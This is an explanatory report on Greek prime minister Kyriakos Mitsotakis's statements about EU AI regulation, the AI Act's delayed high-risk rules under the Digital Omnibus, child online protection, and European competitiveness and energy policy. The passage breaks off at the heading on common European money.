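# Kyriakos Mitsotakis on AI regulation and European competitiveness in EU forums

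## The AI Act, the Draghi report and the forums where EU leaders speak

Kyriakos Mitsotakis has been prime minister of Greece since 2019. His party, New Democracy, belongs to the European People's Party, the centre-right political family that holds the most seats in the European Parliament. He represents Greece in the European Council, where the leaders of the 27 EU countries set the EU's political direction, and his ministers cast Greece's votes on EU laws. Since autumn 2024, after the EU passed a law on artificial intelligence (AI) and amid debate over why Europe's economy is falling behind, he has spoken about AI at EU summits and European conferences.

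### Who decides what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, then amend and adopt them together. The similarly named European Council is a separate body and passes no laws.

All of these groups had a part in making the AI Act, the EU's AI law, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the dates. In October 2020 the leaders invited the Commission to provide, among other things, "a clear, objective definition of high-risk" AI systems. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021. Ministers settled their position in December 2022, and negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal in December 2023. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, more than three and a half years after the leaders' request.

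A prime minister's statement at a summit does not change anyone's legal duties. A leader can influence the conclusions, the joint text that formal summits issue. Leaders normally agree it by consensus, so one of them can hold out for or against a phrase. The Commission usually takes requests in the conclusions seriously, but it decides what to propose. A prime minister can also instruct his own ministers, but most laws pass by a weighted majority and Greece has only about 2% of the EU's population, so it needs allies. At an informal European Council the leaders talk without adopting formal conclusions, and a conference speech is even further from any decision. Leaders also hold meetings on a single subject, as they did on AI in Dublin in November 2026.

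Greece voted for the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record no vote against it, although they name Hungary as voting against two energy laws at the same meeting. Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024) reported that the 27 countries' ministers approved it unanimously. The minutes do not list votes by country, so Greece's yes vote is a safe inference from that unanimity. Greece attached no statement to the vote; only France and Austria did. France wanted the law applied in a way that helps innovation, and Austria thought the exceptions allowing police to use facial recognition and similar technology were too wide.

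### What the AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels by the harm they could do, according to the European Commission's public explainer, *AI Act*. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, in which an authority or a company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for a low score. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, are those where errors can seriously harm people. Their makers must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and check the system against the law's requirements before selling it. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as a chatbot having to make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no new duties.

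The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways, which have different deadlines. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety check.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, often called foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The duties depend on the model's capabilities rather than its eventual use. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk" and presumes this of any model trained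 with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces these rules itself, through its AI Office.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were set to apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for Annex III systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

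### The Draghi report and the speech of September 2025

Before any of those duties applied, debate had shifted to whether Europe's economy could bear them. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, delivered a report on European competitiveness, meaning the ability of Europe's firms and economy to raise productivity and keep up with foreign rivals. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had requested the report the year before, and EU leaders discussed it at their summit that October.

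Draghi attributes Europe's slower productivity growth mainly to its failure to keep up in digital technology. Benizri and Fakirova (2024) give the report's main figures in *Is Europe About to Slow the Pace on Digital Regulations?* Among leading software and internet companies, EU firms account for 7% of research and development spending, against 71% for American firms and 15% for Chinese ones. In technology hardware the shares are 12%, 40% and 19%. European companies put their research money into established industries, above all cars, a pattern economists call the "middle technology trap". Such mid-technology industries account for about half of business research spending in the EU, while in the United States 85% goes to high technology.

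Draghi criticizes both the number and the design of EU digital rules. He counts about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. Many of the laws are precautionary, prescribing how firms must operate to prevent harms that have not yet happened. National governments add their own requirements, and national authorities interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, differently. A firm that wants to assemble a large dataset to train a model must deal with all of this at once. Draghi wants simpler rules, the same enforcement across the EU and no overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act, but he does not oppose digital regulation as such.

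It is harder to say how much of the gap the rules explain. The research figures show where Europe trails, but not why. Draghi also blames thin private investment in start-ups, a shortage of skills and a market still divided along national lines. Counting laws does not measure their costs or what they prevent. Benizri and Fakirova, both lawyers in private practice, doubted in November 2024 that the report would change much, partly because national governments were weak and the report had come out after the European elections.

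A year later, Draghi was more specific about the AI Act. In a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025, he accepted that the first rules, including the bans, had arrived "without major complications" (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). But he wanted the next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted authorities to base enforcement on assessment after the fact, judging models by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. This goes further than a pause, because the Act's high-risk rules rely on checks before a system goes on sale.

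The speech is also the source of several often-cited figures. Draghi said the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU 3. This count does not measure the models' quality or number of users. Between 13% and 21% of Europe's small and medium-sized firms had adopted AI. Natural gas cost nearly four times as much in the EU as in the United States, and industrial electricity on average more than twice as much. Energy prices directly affect AI because power makes up as much as 40% of a data centre's running costs. Draghi expected European data centres to need 70% more electricity by 2030.

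Most of the speech was not about the AI Act. Draghi put Europe's yearly investment needs at nearly €1,200 billion and proposed common debt for common projects. A leader who cites Draghi may therefore be arguing for lighter rules, joint borrowing or cheaper power. Draghi admitted that most of the remedies for energy would be slow, but said regulation was where the Union "can act fastest and most decisively", and the EU did act there first.

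### The Digital Omnibus

The leaders had already been pushing in that direction. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the new AI rules to the October 2024 summit and to a declaration in Budapest on 8 November 2024, which called for "launching a simplification revolution". Simplification is the EU's word for cutting reporting duties and overlapping rules while keeping a law's aims. From February 2025 the Commission produced ten simplification packages. This is a clear case of the European Council steering policy, and it took some twenty months to turn the first call into changed law on AI.

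The package on digital laws, the Digital Omnibus, came out on 19 November 2025. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promised that companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once the necessary standards and support tools were in place, a delay of up to 16 months. According to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were available, and to AI in products twelve months after, with a final date for each. The wider package also contained changes to the GDPR, cookie rules and the reporting of cyberattacks, but the law of June 2026 deals only with AI.

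A company that follows the technical standards can presume that it complies with the Act, but the standards were badly late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation.

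Governments disliked a start date that could move. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark welcomed definite deadlines and Ireland called them essential for legal certainty. Greece was among the 21 governments that commented. The final law has fixed dates. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, but its press release gives no breakdown by country, so it does not show how Greece voted. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

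| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | yes |
| General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | yes |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | unchanged | not yet |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | yes |
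| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | yes |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 | yes |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | no |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | no |

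This delay differs from the pause Draghi wanted, which would have lasted until the drawbacks of the rules were clear. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that standards and national supervisors were not ready, and states that the level of protection stays the same. The EU also did not move to judging systems only after the fact.

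The changes did not satisfy critics of the AI Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. That seems right about the core high-risk duties, which are much the same but apply later, but it understates the other changes. The new law takes AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach, narrows the definition of a safety component, softens the duty on firms to train their staff in AI and adds a ban. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, it will be easy to argue for another delay.

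### Transcripts, doorsteps and briefings

Mitsotakis has expressed his views on these subjects mostly in short remarks, and the reliability of each quotation depends on who recorded it. Official transcripts, such as those his office publishes, are the best evidence of his wording. When he spoke in Greek, however, the English version is a translation, and a distinction between "delaying" and "suspending" a rule may be the translator's.

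A doorstep statement, the short remarks a leader makes to the press on arriving at a summit, is also in his own words, but he makes it before the discussion starts. It shows what he wanted the public to hear him raise, but not whether he raised it in the meeting or whether anyone agreed.

Reporters covering closed meetings rely heavily on officials who brief them anonymously, whom the Greek press usually calls "government sources". These officials work for the prime minister and have an incentive to present him as active and influential. Their briefings are good evidence of what the government wanted reported but weaker evidence of what he told the other leaders, so their words should not be quoted as his.

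Press paraphrase is the least reliable guide to wording, though an independent reporter may include what a government would leave out. Press reports can also get basic facts wrong. Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) attributed a vote by the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers, to the European Council, which is made up of leaders. Summit conclusions are a reliable text, but all 27 leaders adopt them, so a sentence that matches something Mitsotakis had asked for does not show that he put it there.

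## How Mitsotakis weighs AI risks against innovation

Mitsotakis has explained his views on AI rules most fully in public conversations at technology and business events. His office has published transcripts of three, from November 2024, May 2026 and July 2026. He seems to have spoken English each time, so the wording is probably his own. He wants strict rules against a few harms, above all to children and elections, and fewer obstacles for companies in other areas. But he is much more specific about the harms than about which rules should be removed.

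### The harms he names

At the GenAI Summit in November 2024, Mitsotakis talked with Andreas Stavropoulos, a member of his AI advisory committee. He accepted that "some regulation will be necessary", according to the Prime Minister of Greece's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ discussion with Andreas Stavropoulos* (2024). He said he cared about AI's effects on democracy and on children and teenagers.

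Mitsotakis's main worry about democracy is faked content. That same day someone had published a false post in the name of his minister of state, and he noted that there was easily enough footage of himself to make a fake video. In July 2026, with a Greek election due the following spring, he told Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, that if he could have one regulatory battle with the technology companies, it would be over "some sort of watermarking technique" to identify AI-made video. He said he had raised the threat to elections "repeatedly at the European Council" but doubted that there was time to do much before the next ones, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his conversation with the President* (2026).

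The AI Act already requires such marking, though the Digital Omnibus gave older systems until December 2026 to comply. Mitsotakis mentioned neither fact. The requirement applies in time for the Greek election, but it will not stop hostile actors from removing the mark or using a system that never adds one. He may want something tougher but has not described it.

Mitsotakis's concern for children began with social media, whose algorithms he called addictive by design, and with schoolwork. He asked Stavropoulos how a child will learn to write if a language model can do it better. He urged caution in schools, though less in universities. In May 2026 he added AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, in a conversation with Mati Staniszewski, chief executive of the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which had just signed an agreement with the Greek government. According to the Prime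 Minister of Greece's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his conversation with the Chief Executive* (2026), he said it was "simply not acceptable" that a child might take such a product for a substitute for human company. He expected companions to be the next target of regulation after social media. He does not oppose AI in schools in principle, and cited a partnership with OpenAI to provide tools for pupils and teachers.

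Mitsotakis has become more worried about jobs. In 2024 he did not expect a "jobs extinction", at least in the short to medium term. In 2026 he expected "a massive disruption in the labour market" and told Staniszewski that ElevenLabs was competing directly with call centres. He feared a backlash if the gains went mostly to capital and the big technology companies. Toumasis (2026) reported in *Μητσοτάκης από Δουβλίνο* that Mitsotakis raised jobs and education again in Dublin that November. He wants to prepare students better and manage the transition, but has not asked for a rule on AI to protect jobs.

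Mitsotakis gave his fullest account of AI's dangers at the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 (dated in the written text, Permanent Mission of Greece to the United Nations, *Security Council High-Level Open Debate*, 2025). He warned that in the wrong hands AI could spread disinformation, amplify cyberattacks and make armed conflict more likely. He compared governing AI to controlling nuclear weapons and called for new international mechanisms, but also argued that "we, too" must invest in military AI, under human oversight (wording as delivered in Prime Minister of Greece, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ speech*). According to the United Nations (2025) summary of his General Assembly speech that month, he also warned that AI without safeguards could become extremely dangerous. He sounds quite different with EU officials. Nine days after the Security Council speech, he discussed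 simplification with a Commission vice-president without any talk of danger. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the speech was largely about war and security and the AI Act exempts national-security uses. Still, he has not asked the EU for anything as ambitious as the mechanisms he called for in New York.

### The rules he would ease

In 2024 Mitsotakis took the AI Act as given and asked what Greece could do within it. He suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. He also wanted to make anonymous data easier to use, without a "data protection mentality that may come from the previous century". EU privacy law does not apply to truly anonymous data, so he was presumably referring to the difficulty of proving that data is anonymous.

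His bigger complaint was about the number of rulebooks, and he argued more for common rules than for weak ones. He said a start-up has one regulatory environment in the United States but 27 in Europe, which is one reason companies leave. In May 2025 he told an audience of founders that the single market is "there on paper" but "not really there" (Prime Minister of Greece's office, 2025). He backs a "28th regime", an optional set of EU-wide company rules that a start-up could use in place of national ones.

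Three meetings in 2025 show how he put these views to other EU politicians, though the records vary in quality. Protothema's *Kyriakos Mitsotakis* reports, without quoting him directly, two points he made at a European People's Party gathering in Valencia on 30 April. He told Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, that the EU must balance rules for platforms and technology companies against innovation. To Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, he stressed the need for an ethical and safety framework for AI that protects users without restricting innovation. The article reads like a government briefing. Hardly anyone would disagree with either point as reported, and the article does not explain whether he thought the AI Act already provided such a framework.

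António Costa, the president of the European Council, visited Athens on 15 September 2025, the day before Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. Asked how Europe could compete with the United States and China, Mitsotakis welcomed the Commission's "omnibus legislation". This cannot have been the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed two months later. Mitsotakis also passed on a request from Greek start-ups he had met three days before. In the European Commission's *European Council President António COSTA in Greece*, an automatic transcript of what seems to be an interpreter's English, they want a "20. 7th state", which is almost certainly a garbled "28th regime", a common legal status for companies. The newspaper To Vima fairly summarised this as a need to reform EU regulations so that start-ups and small technology firms could operate across Europe, but readers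 could easily mistake that for a call to cut AI rules.

When Virkkunen visited Athens on 3 October 2025, Mitsotakis mentioned "innovation and simplification efforts" before the cameras and said he was eager to see how Greece could support her initiatives. This was support for simplification in general, offered about seven weeks before the Commission proposed its changes to the AI Act. He then raised the protection of minors, which he called "very dear to my heart", according to his office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ meeting with Executive Vice-President of the European Commission*. Virkkunen's published reply covered critical technologies and security but not minors, although the Greek briefing lists a common age limit for social media among the topics of the meeting.

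### What he has said about the AI Act itself

His sharpest known criticism of the Act came in the conversation with Metsola in July 2026. He said some big American companies were telling Europeans that EU regulation prevented them from offering certain products in Europe, which made him ask whether the EU had taken some of its regulation "maybe a step too far". He said the EU had set the standards on data protection and was "again ahead of the curve" with the AI Act, but he did not want to lose access to cutting-edge know-how because Europe had become a "regulatory nightmare" for these companies.

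This complaint concerns the overall effect of EU rules and relies on what the companies say, though they have an obvious interest in blaming the law. Mitsotakis named no company, product or article of law. A firm may also hold back a product because of privacy or competition law, in which case changing the AI Act would not help.

Mitsotakis is not known to have criticised a particular provision of the AI Act, backed a delay to it or taken a position on the Digital Omnibus. The closest he has come to discussing a provision is his praise for sandboxes, which the Act provides for. In July 2026 he urged the EU to "pass the omnibus laws", but he was talking about European manufacturers and Chinese competition, and ministers had already adopted the changes to the AI Act on 29 June.

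In February 2026, his government's delegation in the Council proposed December 2027 as the starting date for all high-risk rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Greece therefore wanted a delay, but a shorter one than the EU adopted for AI in regulated products. Mitsotakis presumably approved of this, though that is inferred from his role as prime minister, not from anything he has said.

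His government must also apply the Act in Greece. On 21 June 2026 it opened a consultation on a bill that would set up oversight bodies, complaint procedures, penalties and a sandbox for start-ups and small firms (Protothema's *Greece opens public consultation on national framework for regulating AI* (2026)). Under the original timetable, most of the Act's rules were due to take effect six weeks later. The EU justified its delay partly by citing the lack of national supervisors, so some of the uncertainty companies complained about came from national governments rather than the EU.

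### A common age limit for social media

Mitsotakis names specific areas where he wants more regulation. In the conversation with Staniszewski, he said "do not overregulate" but "double down" on the protection of children and on mental health. He had made a similar argument in a letter to Ursula von der Leyen on 8 April 2026, the day he announced that Greece would ban under-15s from social media from 1 January 2027. He wrote that Europe should choose its regulatory battles wisely and that this was one of them.

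Mitsotakis asked for a European "digital age of majority" at 15, an EU-wide ban on social media access below that age, and a unified framework by the end of 2026, according to Protothema's *Letter from Mitsotakis to von der Leyen on protecting minors* (2026). All platforms with users under 15 would have to use the same age-verification system and recheck ages twice a year. National governments and the Commission would investigate breaches together and impose penalties faster. He repeated the main requests on 16 April in a video conference called by Emmanuel Macron, the French president. Von der Leyen and representatives of 14 EU countries took part, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's office (2026).

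In September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would bar children under 13 from social media and set 15 as the minimum age for a personal account (Παπαδόπουλος, 2026, *Κομισιόν*). This phased approach is softer than the ban Mitsotakis had asked for. iefimerida.gr's *EU KIDS Act* (2026) presents the proposal as the European outcome of a Greek initiative. Greece was early and persistent, but France and others also pressed for an age limit, so it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Mitsotakis. A committee of the European Parliament was still discussing the proposal on 10 November (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026, *Σταδιακή πρόσβαση των ανηλίκων στα μέσα κοινωνικής δικτύωσης προτείνει η Κομισιόν*), so a framework by the end of the year looks out of reach.

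A common age limit fits quite well with his case for start-ups. He objects mainly to having 27 sets of rules, and one limit with one verification system would avoid adding to them. Most of the services he has in mind belong to very large companies, which can afford to comply.

A ban in Greece alone fits less well, because it adds the kind of national difference that he complains about. Parapolitika reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, responding to Mitsotakis's letter, supported national age limits but said that countries could not impose duties on platforms beyond those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the single market had to stay coherent. Mitsotakis can answer that he asked primarily for a European rule, and that Greece is acting alone only until there is one.

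His letter contained no exemption for small companies, and a new platform with ten employees would find repeated age checks harder to manage than Meta would. A publicly provided tool would reduce this burden but not remove it. Rules on AI companions could raise the same problem for young AI companies, perhaps including suppliers of voice technology such as ElevenLabs. He has not explained how he would spare such companies.

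Some of the opposition is unrelated to business. On 19 May 2026, 252 Greek and international organisations wrote to Mitsotakis and several of his ministers with their concerns about the Greek ban, which belongs to the part of his programme where he wants the state to do more. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2026) published the letter.

### Whether cutting rules weakens oversight

The opposite criticism is that Europe is giving up protections for little in return. Csernatoni (2025) argues in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, that the EU's turn towards deregulation risks "trading away democratic safeguards" while leaving in place the main obstacles to European AI, which are a lack of funding, a fragmented market and dependence on foreign infrastructure. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the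 United States. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2%.

Csernatoni also thinks the EU would lose influence abroad. Companies and governments elsewhere often adopt EU standards because the European market is large, but they have less reason to follow rules that the EU itself is retreating from. Her best example of a lost protection is the AI liability directive, a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court. The Commission dropped it in 2025.

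That example supports her claim about safeguards, since withdrawing the proposal left victims without a remedy the EU had planned for them. The claim that rules matter little for investment is weaker because the funding figures, like Draghi's research figures, do not show how much of the gap regulation causes. Csernatoni herself accepts that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, deters founders and investors, and that simpler rules applied uniformly can help. She was writing six months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so she was warning about the general direction, not judging that law.

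The best argument for simplification is that a badly prepared rule can cost a lot and protect nobody. Without the delay, companies would have faced the high-risk duties while most of the standards were still missing. Small firms, unlike large ones, often cannot afford lawyers to guess what the law requires. Some duties also overlapped, such as those on machinery before the Omnibus. The EU says the level of protection stays the same, which is mostly true of the text of the law, but a job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will lack protections that the original timetable would have provided.

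Mitsotakis has not replied to Csernatoni, but he largely agrees with her about funding. He told Metsola that most investment in AI infrastructure would have to come from private capital and complained that European savings flow to the United States. He does not promise that lighter rules would produce European rivals to the largest American models. He thinks "the jury is still out" on whether Europe can compete there and puts more hope in companies that build applications. He acknowledges that the EU set the standard for data protection but seems to value that standing less than access to the newest products.

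He is not known to have answered the point about democratic oversight. He talks about elections, children and jobs, but hardly ever about software that rejects job or loan applicants, or about police use of facial recognition. The AI Act's bans and strictest obligations largely concern such cases. He could accept deep cuts to that part of the law and still keep every protection he has asked for, or he might want it left unchanged, with better preparation.

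## What Mitsotakis asks the EU to do about competitiveness

At EU summits, Mitsotakis treats competitiveness mostly as a matter of energy costs and consumer prices. His office has published transcripts of three doorstep statements and one press conference from October 2024 to February 2026, and he does not mention AI in any of them.

### Four statements in sixteen months

Arriving at the European Council in Brussels in October 2024, Mitsotakis declared "the full support of the Greek government" for Draghi's proposals and added that the EU lacked the economic means to reach its ambitious goals, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ Statements upon his arrival at the European Council*. This is his broadest endorsement of Draghi but also his vaguest, since he did not say which proposals mattered most to him. They include joint debt, which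 several governments reject.

He was more specific the next month, when the leaders discussed the report with Draghi in Budapest on 8 November 2024. The Greek news agency AMNA's *PM Mitsotakis* places the meeting in Brussels, but the Prime Minister of Greece's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ Press Conference* (2024) and Agence Europe's *European leaders united on reducing regulatory burden and strengthening internal market* both confirm that it was in Budapest. Mitsotakis singled out innovation and productivity, energy, and defence ("military autonomy" in the English transcript). He thought the leaders now agreed on moving "from words to deeds". According to Agence Europe, they agreed to simplify rules for business after failing to agree on a large increase in investment.

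In his opening remarks at the European Council of October 2025, Mitsotakis spoke about defence, housing and energy, and no longer mentioned innovation. He said that "European competitiveness cannot exist without low energy prices", according to his office's *Statements upon his arrival at the European Council, in Brussels*. He accepted the goal of climate neutrality by 2050 but asked for "flexibility", meaning fast progress with mature technologies and more time for unproven or expensive ones.

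At an informal retreat of EU leaders at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, on 12 February 2026, Mitsotakis argued that voters will accept hard decisions only if competitiveness brings them better jobs and lower prices. He also said that Greece had put forward "very specific proposals" on bureaucracy and the single market (Prime Minister of Greece, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ statement upon his arrival*).

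### The Greek proposals for Alden Biesen

Greece does not seem to have published these proposals, so it is unclear whether they mention AI or digital rules. *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat* (Papunen and Worum, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a paper by Germany, Italy and Belgium and another by six northern countries, but none by Greece. Mitsotakis may have meant several earlier submissions. The Hellenic Competition Commission's *Tackling Unjustified Territorial Supply Constraints* cites one example, a joint paper by Greece and seven other countries against manufacturers' limits on where retailers can buy their goods.

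Greece also attended the meeting of 19 countries that Germany, Italy and Belgium called just before the retreat. The 19 countries based their demands on the three governments' paper. *Elements for an ambitious 2026 European competitiveness agenda* (2026), an unsigned draft of 9 February, is probably a version of that paper. The draft does not mention AI, but it proposes screening all EU law for acts to simplify or withdraw, which could in principle include the AI Act. Greece's attendance does not mean that it supports everything in the draft.

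Mitsotakis had committed himself more directly in October 2025, when he and 18 other leaders wrote to António Costa to ask for the retreat. They wanted a constant stream of simplification packages and the withdrawal of unnecessary laws. They also asked for lighter reporting duties for small and medium-sized firms, including under the GDPR, the only digital law they named. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR a month later in the Digital Omnibus, though it had started preparing that package before the letter.

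### Less bureaucracy and a more complete single market

The case for completing the single market starts from the barriers that remain between EU countries. Papunen and Worum cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that these barriers are equivalent to a tariff of 45% on goods and 110% on services. Economists usually infer such figures by comparing trade between countries with trade within them, so the figures also reflect differences in language and taste, which no law could remove.

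Mitsotakis's main remedy for companies is the 28th regime. In Budapest he called it perhaps the most important idea for Greek start-ups. A founder in Athens could set up a company once, under rules that investors and partners in every EU country would recognise, and save the legal fees of adapting to each country's rules. The leaders backed the idea at Alden Biesen. The regime would do little about the AI Act, which is already a single law for all 27 countries.

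He wants the single market to narrow price differences for shoppers. In May 2024 he wrote to von der Leyen about inflation and the prices of essential goods. A Commission spokesperson called the letter a contribution to thinking about the single market's future, according to Proto Thema's *Commission welcomes Mitsotakis letter on inflation* (2024). A manufacturer can more easily charge more for the same detergent in Greece than in Germany if it stops Greek supermarkets from buying through German wholesalers. Competition authorities can already act against some of these restrictions, but the Hellenic Competition Commission says the cases are complex and slow.

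The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, complained two weeks after the retreat that the competitiveness debate too often came down to a desire for deregulation, according to Agence Europe's *Caution over ‘EU’ preference, closer cooperation on investment, social model*. Spain had not been invited to the meeting of 19. There is no known reply from Mitsotakis, but their positions may be closer than Sánchez's complaint suggests, since Sánchez's programme begins with simplification through harmonisation and Mitsotakis's usual complaint is that companies face 27 sets of rules.

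On the eve of the retreat, campaigners made a stronger objection in a letter to Mitsotakis, which Greenpeace published. They warned that the German-Italian plans would dismantle checks and balances in EU lawmaking. The draft of 9 February gives them some grounds, since it includes an "emergency brake" that a single country could ask to use against a law that had become too burdensome during negotiations. After the retreat, von der Leyen promised expiry dates in new laws and fewer laws that each country must write into its own legislation, but she did not take up the emergency brake.

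### Jobs, prices and public support

At Alden Biesen, Mitsotakis called competitiveness "a rather abstract concept" unless it brings more and better-paid jobs and, "above all", lower prices. Otherwise, he said, governments would struggle to win support for the decisions ahead. He did not say which decisions. Reforms often hurt particular groups quickly, while the benefits arrive later and are spread thinly, so voters who notice only the losses may turn against the whole programme.

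Whether his remedies would pass this test depends on competition, because a company that saves money on paperwork or electricity will cut its prices only if rivals force it to. Another of his requests could reduce competition. At the Delphi Economic Forum in April 2026 he said "we need to change our merger rules" and doubted that Europe could create Airbus under the present ones, according to the Prime Minister of Greece's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his discussion* (2026). He was talking about defence, where governments are the customers, but the leaders also want to allow more mergers in sectors such as telecoms, where fewer competitors could mean higher bills.

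AI poses a similar difficulty because it could make European companies more productive while eliminating jobs. Mitsotakis expects it to disrupt the labour market heavily. By his own argument, AI-led growth that eliminates jobs would not win the public support he wants.

### A joined-up energy market

He is most detailed on energy. Electricity prices can differ widely between neighbouring countries. The Press Project's *Mitsotakis urges von der Leyen for urgent EU action* gives an extreme example from the time of an earlier letter he wrote, when the price per megawatt-hour reached €940 in Hungary but was €61 in Austria. Such gaps can open when the power lines between two areas are full and cheap electricity cannot get to where it is needed.

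One of the two changes he proposed in Budapest was to build more power lines between countries, perhaps with European public money. These bring real but uneven gains, because a country that exports cheap power may see its own prices rise. At Delphi he complained that countries with cheap energy "don't necessarily want to share it". By then Greece had become a net exporter of power, with lower prices than many of its neighbours by his account, so more power lines could raise prices for Greek consumers too.

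He also wrote to von der Leyen to propose a task force on cross-border energy flows, according to CE Report's *Greek PM Proposes Energy Reforms to EU Commission President*. Proto Thema's *The Commission accepted Mitsotakis’ proposal* reported before the retreat that the Commission had set one up for south-eastern Europe. This is one of the few times his requests have led to an identifiable EU action.

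In Budapest, he also proposed stopping natural gas from setting the price of electricity. In the EU's wholesale markets, power plants offer electricity, and the market accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand. Every plant whose offer is accepted receives the price of the last accepted offer. Suppose wind farms offer power at €10 per megawatt-hour and a gas plant at €100. If demand is high enough to need the gas plant, the wind farms also receive €100. In a July 2022 paper, Greece had already asked for a market design that would separate electricity prices from gas prices. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a power market design* (2022) reproduces that paper.

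Economists who defend the present system note that it brings the cheapest plants into use first and rewards investment in them. If governments capped what wind and solar farms earn, consumers might save money now, but investors could build fewer of them. Long-term fixed-price contracts can reduce that risk, though the buyer overpays if market prices fall below the fixed price. Mitsotakis did not discuss this in Budapest. At Alden Biesen other leaders raised the pricing system too, and von der Leyen promised to present options for changing it.

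He has also moved towards easing climate costs for industry. In March 2026 he and nine other leaders asked the EU to slow the withdrawal of free emission permits, which spare factories part of the cost of their carbon emissions. According to Papunen and Worum, Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had argued at Alden Biesen that the EU must not punish countries that had invested heavily in the green transition. Mitsotakis argues for giving immature technologies more time, but this does not address Orpo's concern. A Finnish company that has already paid for cleaner production would lose part of its advantage over one that waited.

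Mitsotakis was still dissatisfied in October 2026, after war in Iran had disrupted energy supplies. When he arrived at that month's summit, he asked for a European answer on energy, iefimerida.gr reported. He later said the summit's conclusions did not match the urgency of the situation, according to News.gr's *Ο Κυριάκος Μητσοτάκης στη Σύνοδο Κορυφής* (2026).

### From electricity prices to data centres

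Electricity prices affect where companies build data centres because, as Draghi noted, power can make up as much as 40% of a centre's running costs. Those costs exclude the building and the chips, so cheaper power reduces the total cost by a smaller share. But a company can train an AI model far from its customers, so it has good reason to look for a site with cheap power and a quick grid connection.

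Of Mitsotakis's two energy proposals, cheaper electricity across the EU would narrow the gap with the United States. New power lines would mostly change the differences within Europe, making expensive regions more attractive for data centres and cheap ones possibly less so.

Draghi explicitly connects energy and AI, but Mitsotakis does not in his summit statements. At Delphi, the moderator asked him how Europe could meet its energy needs as AI pushed up demand. He talked about power lines, imported gas, Greece's move away from coal and the need to "go big on nuclear", without mentioning AI or data centres. His energy policy might help AI companies, but he argues for it on behalf of households and industry in general.

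### Common European money

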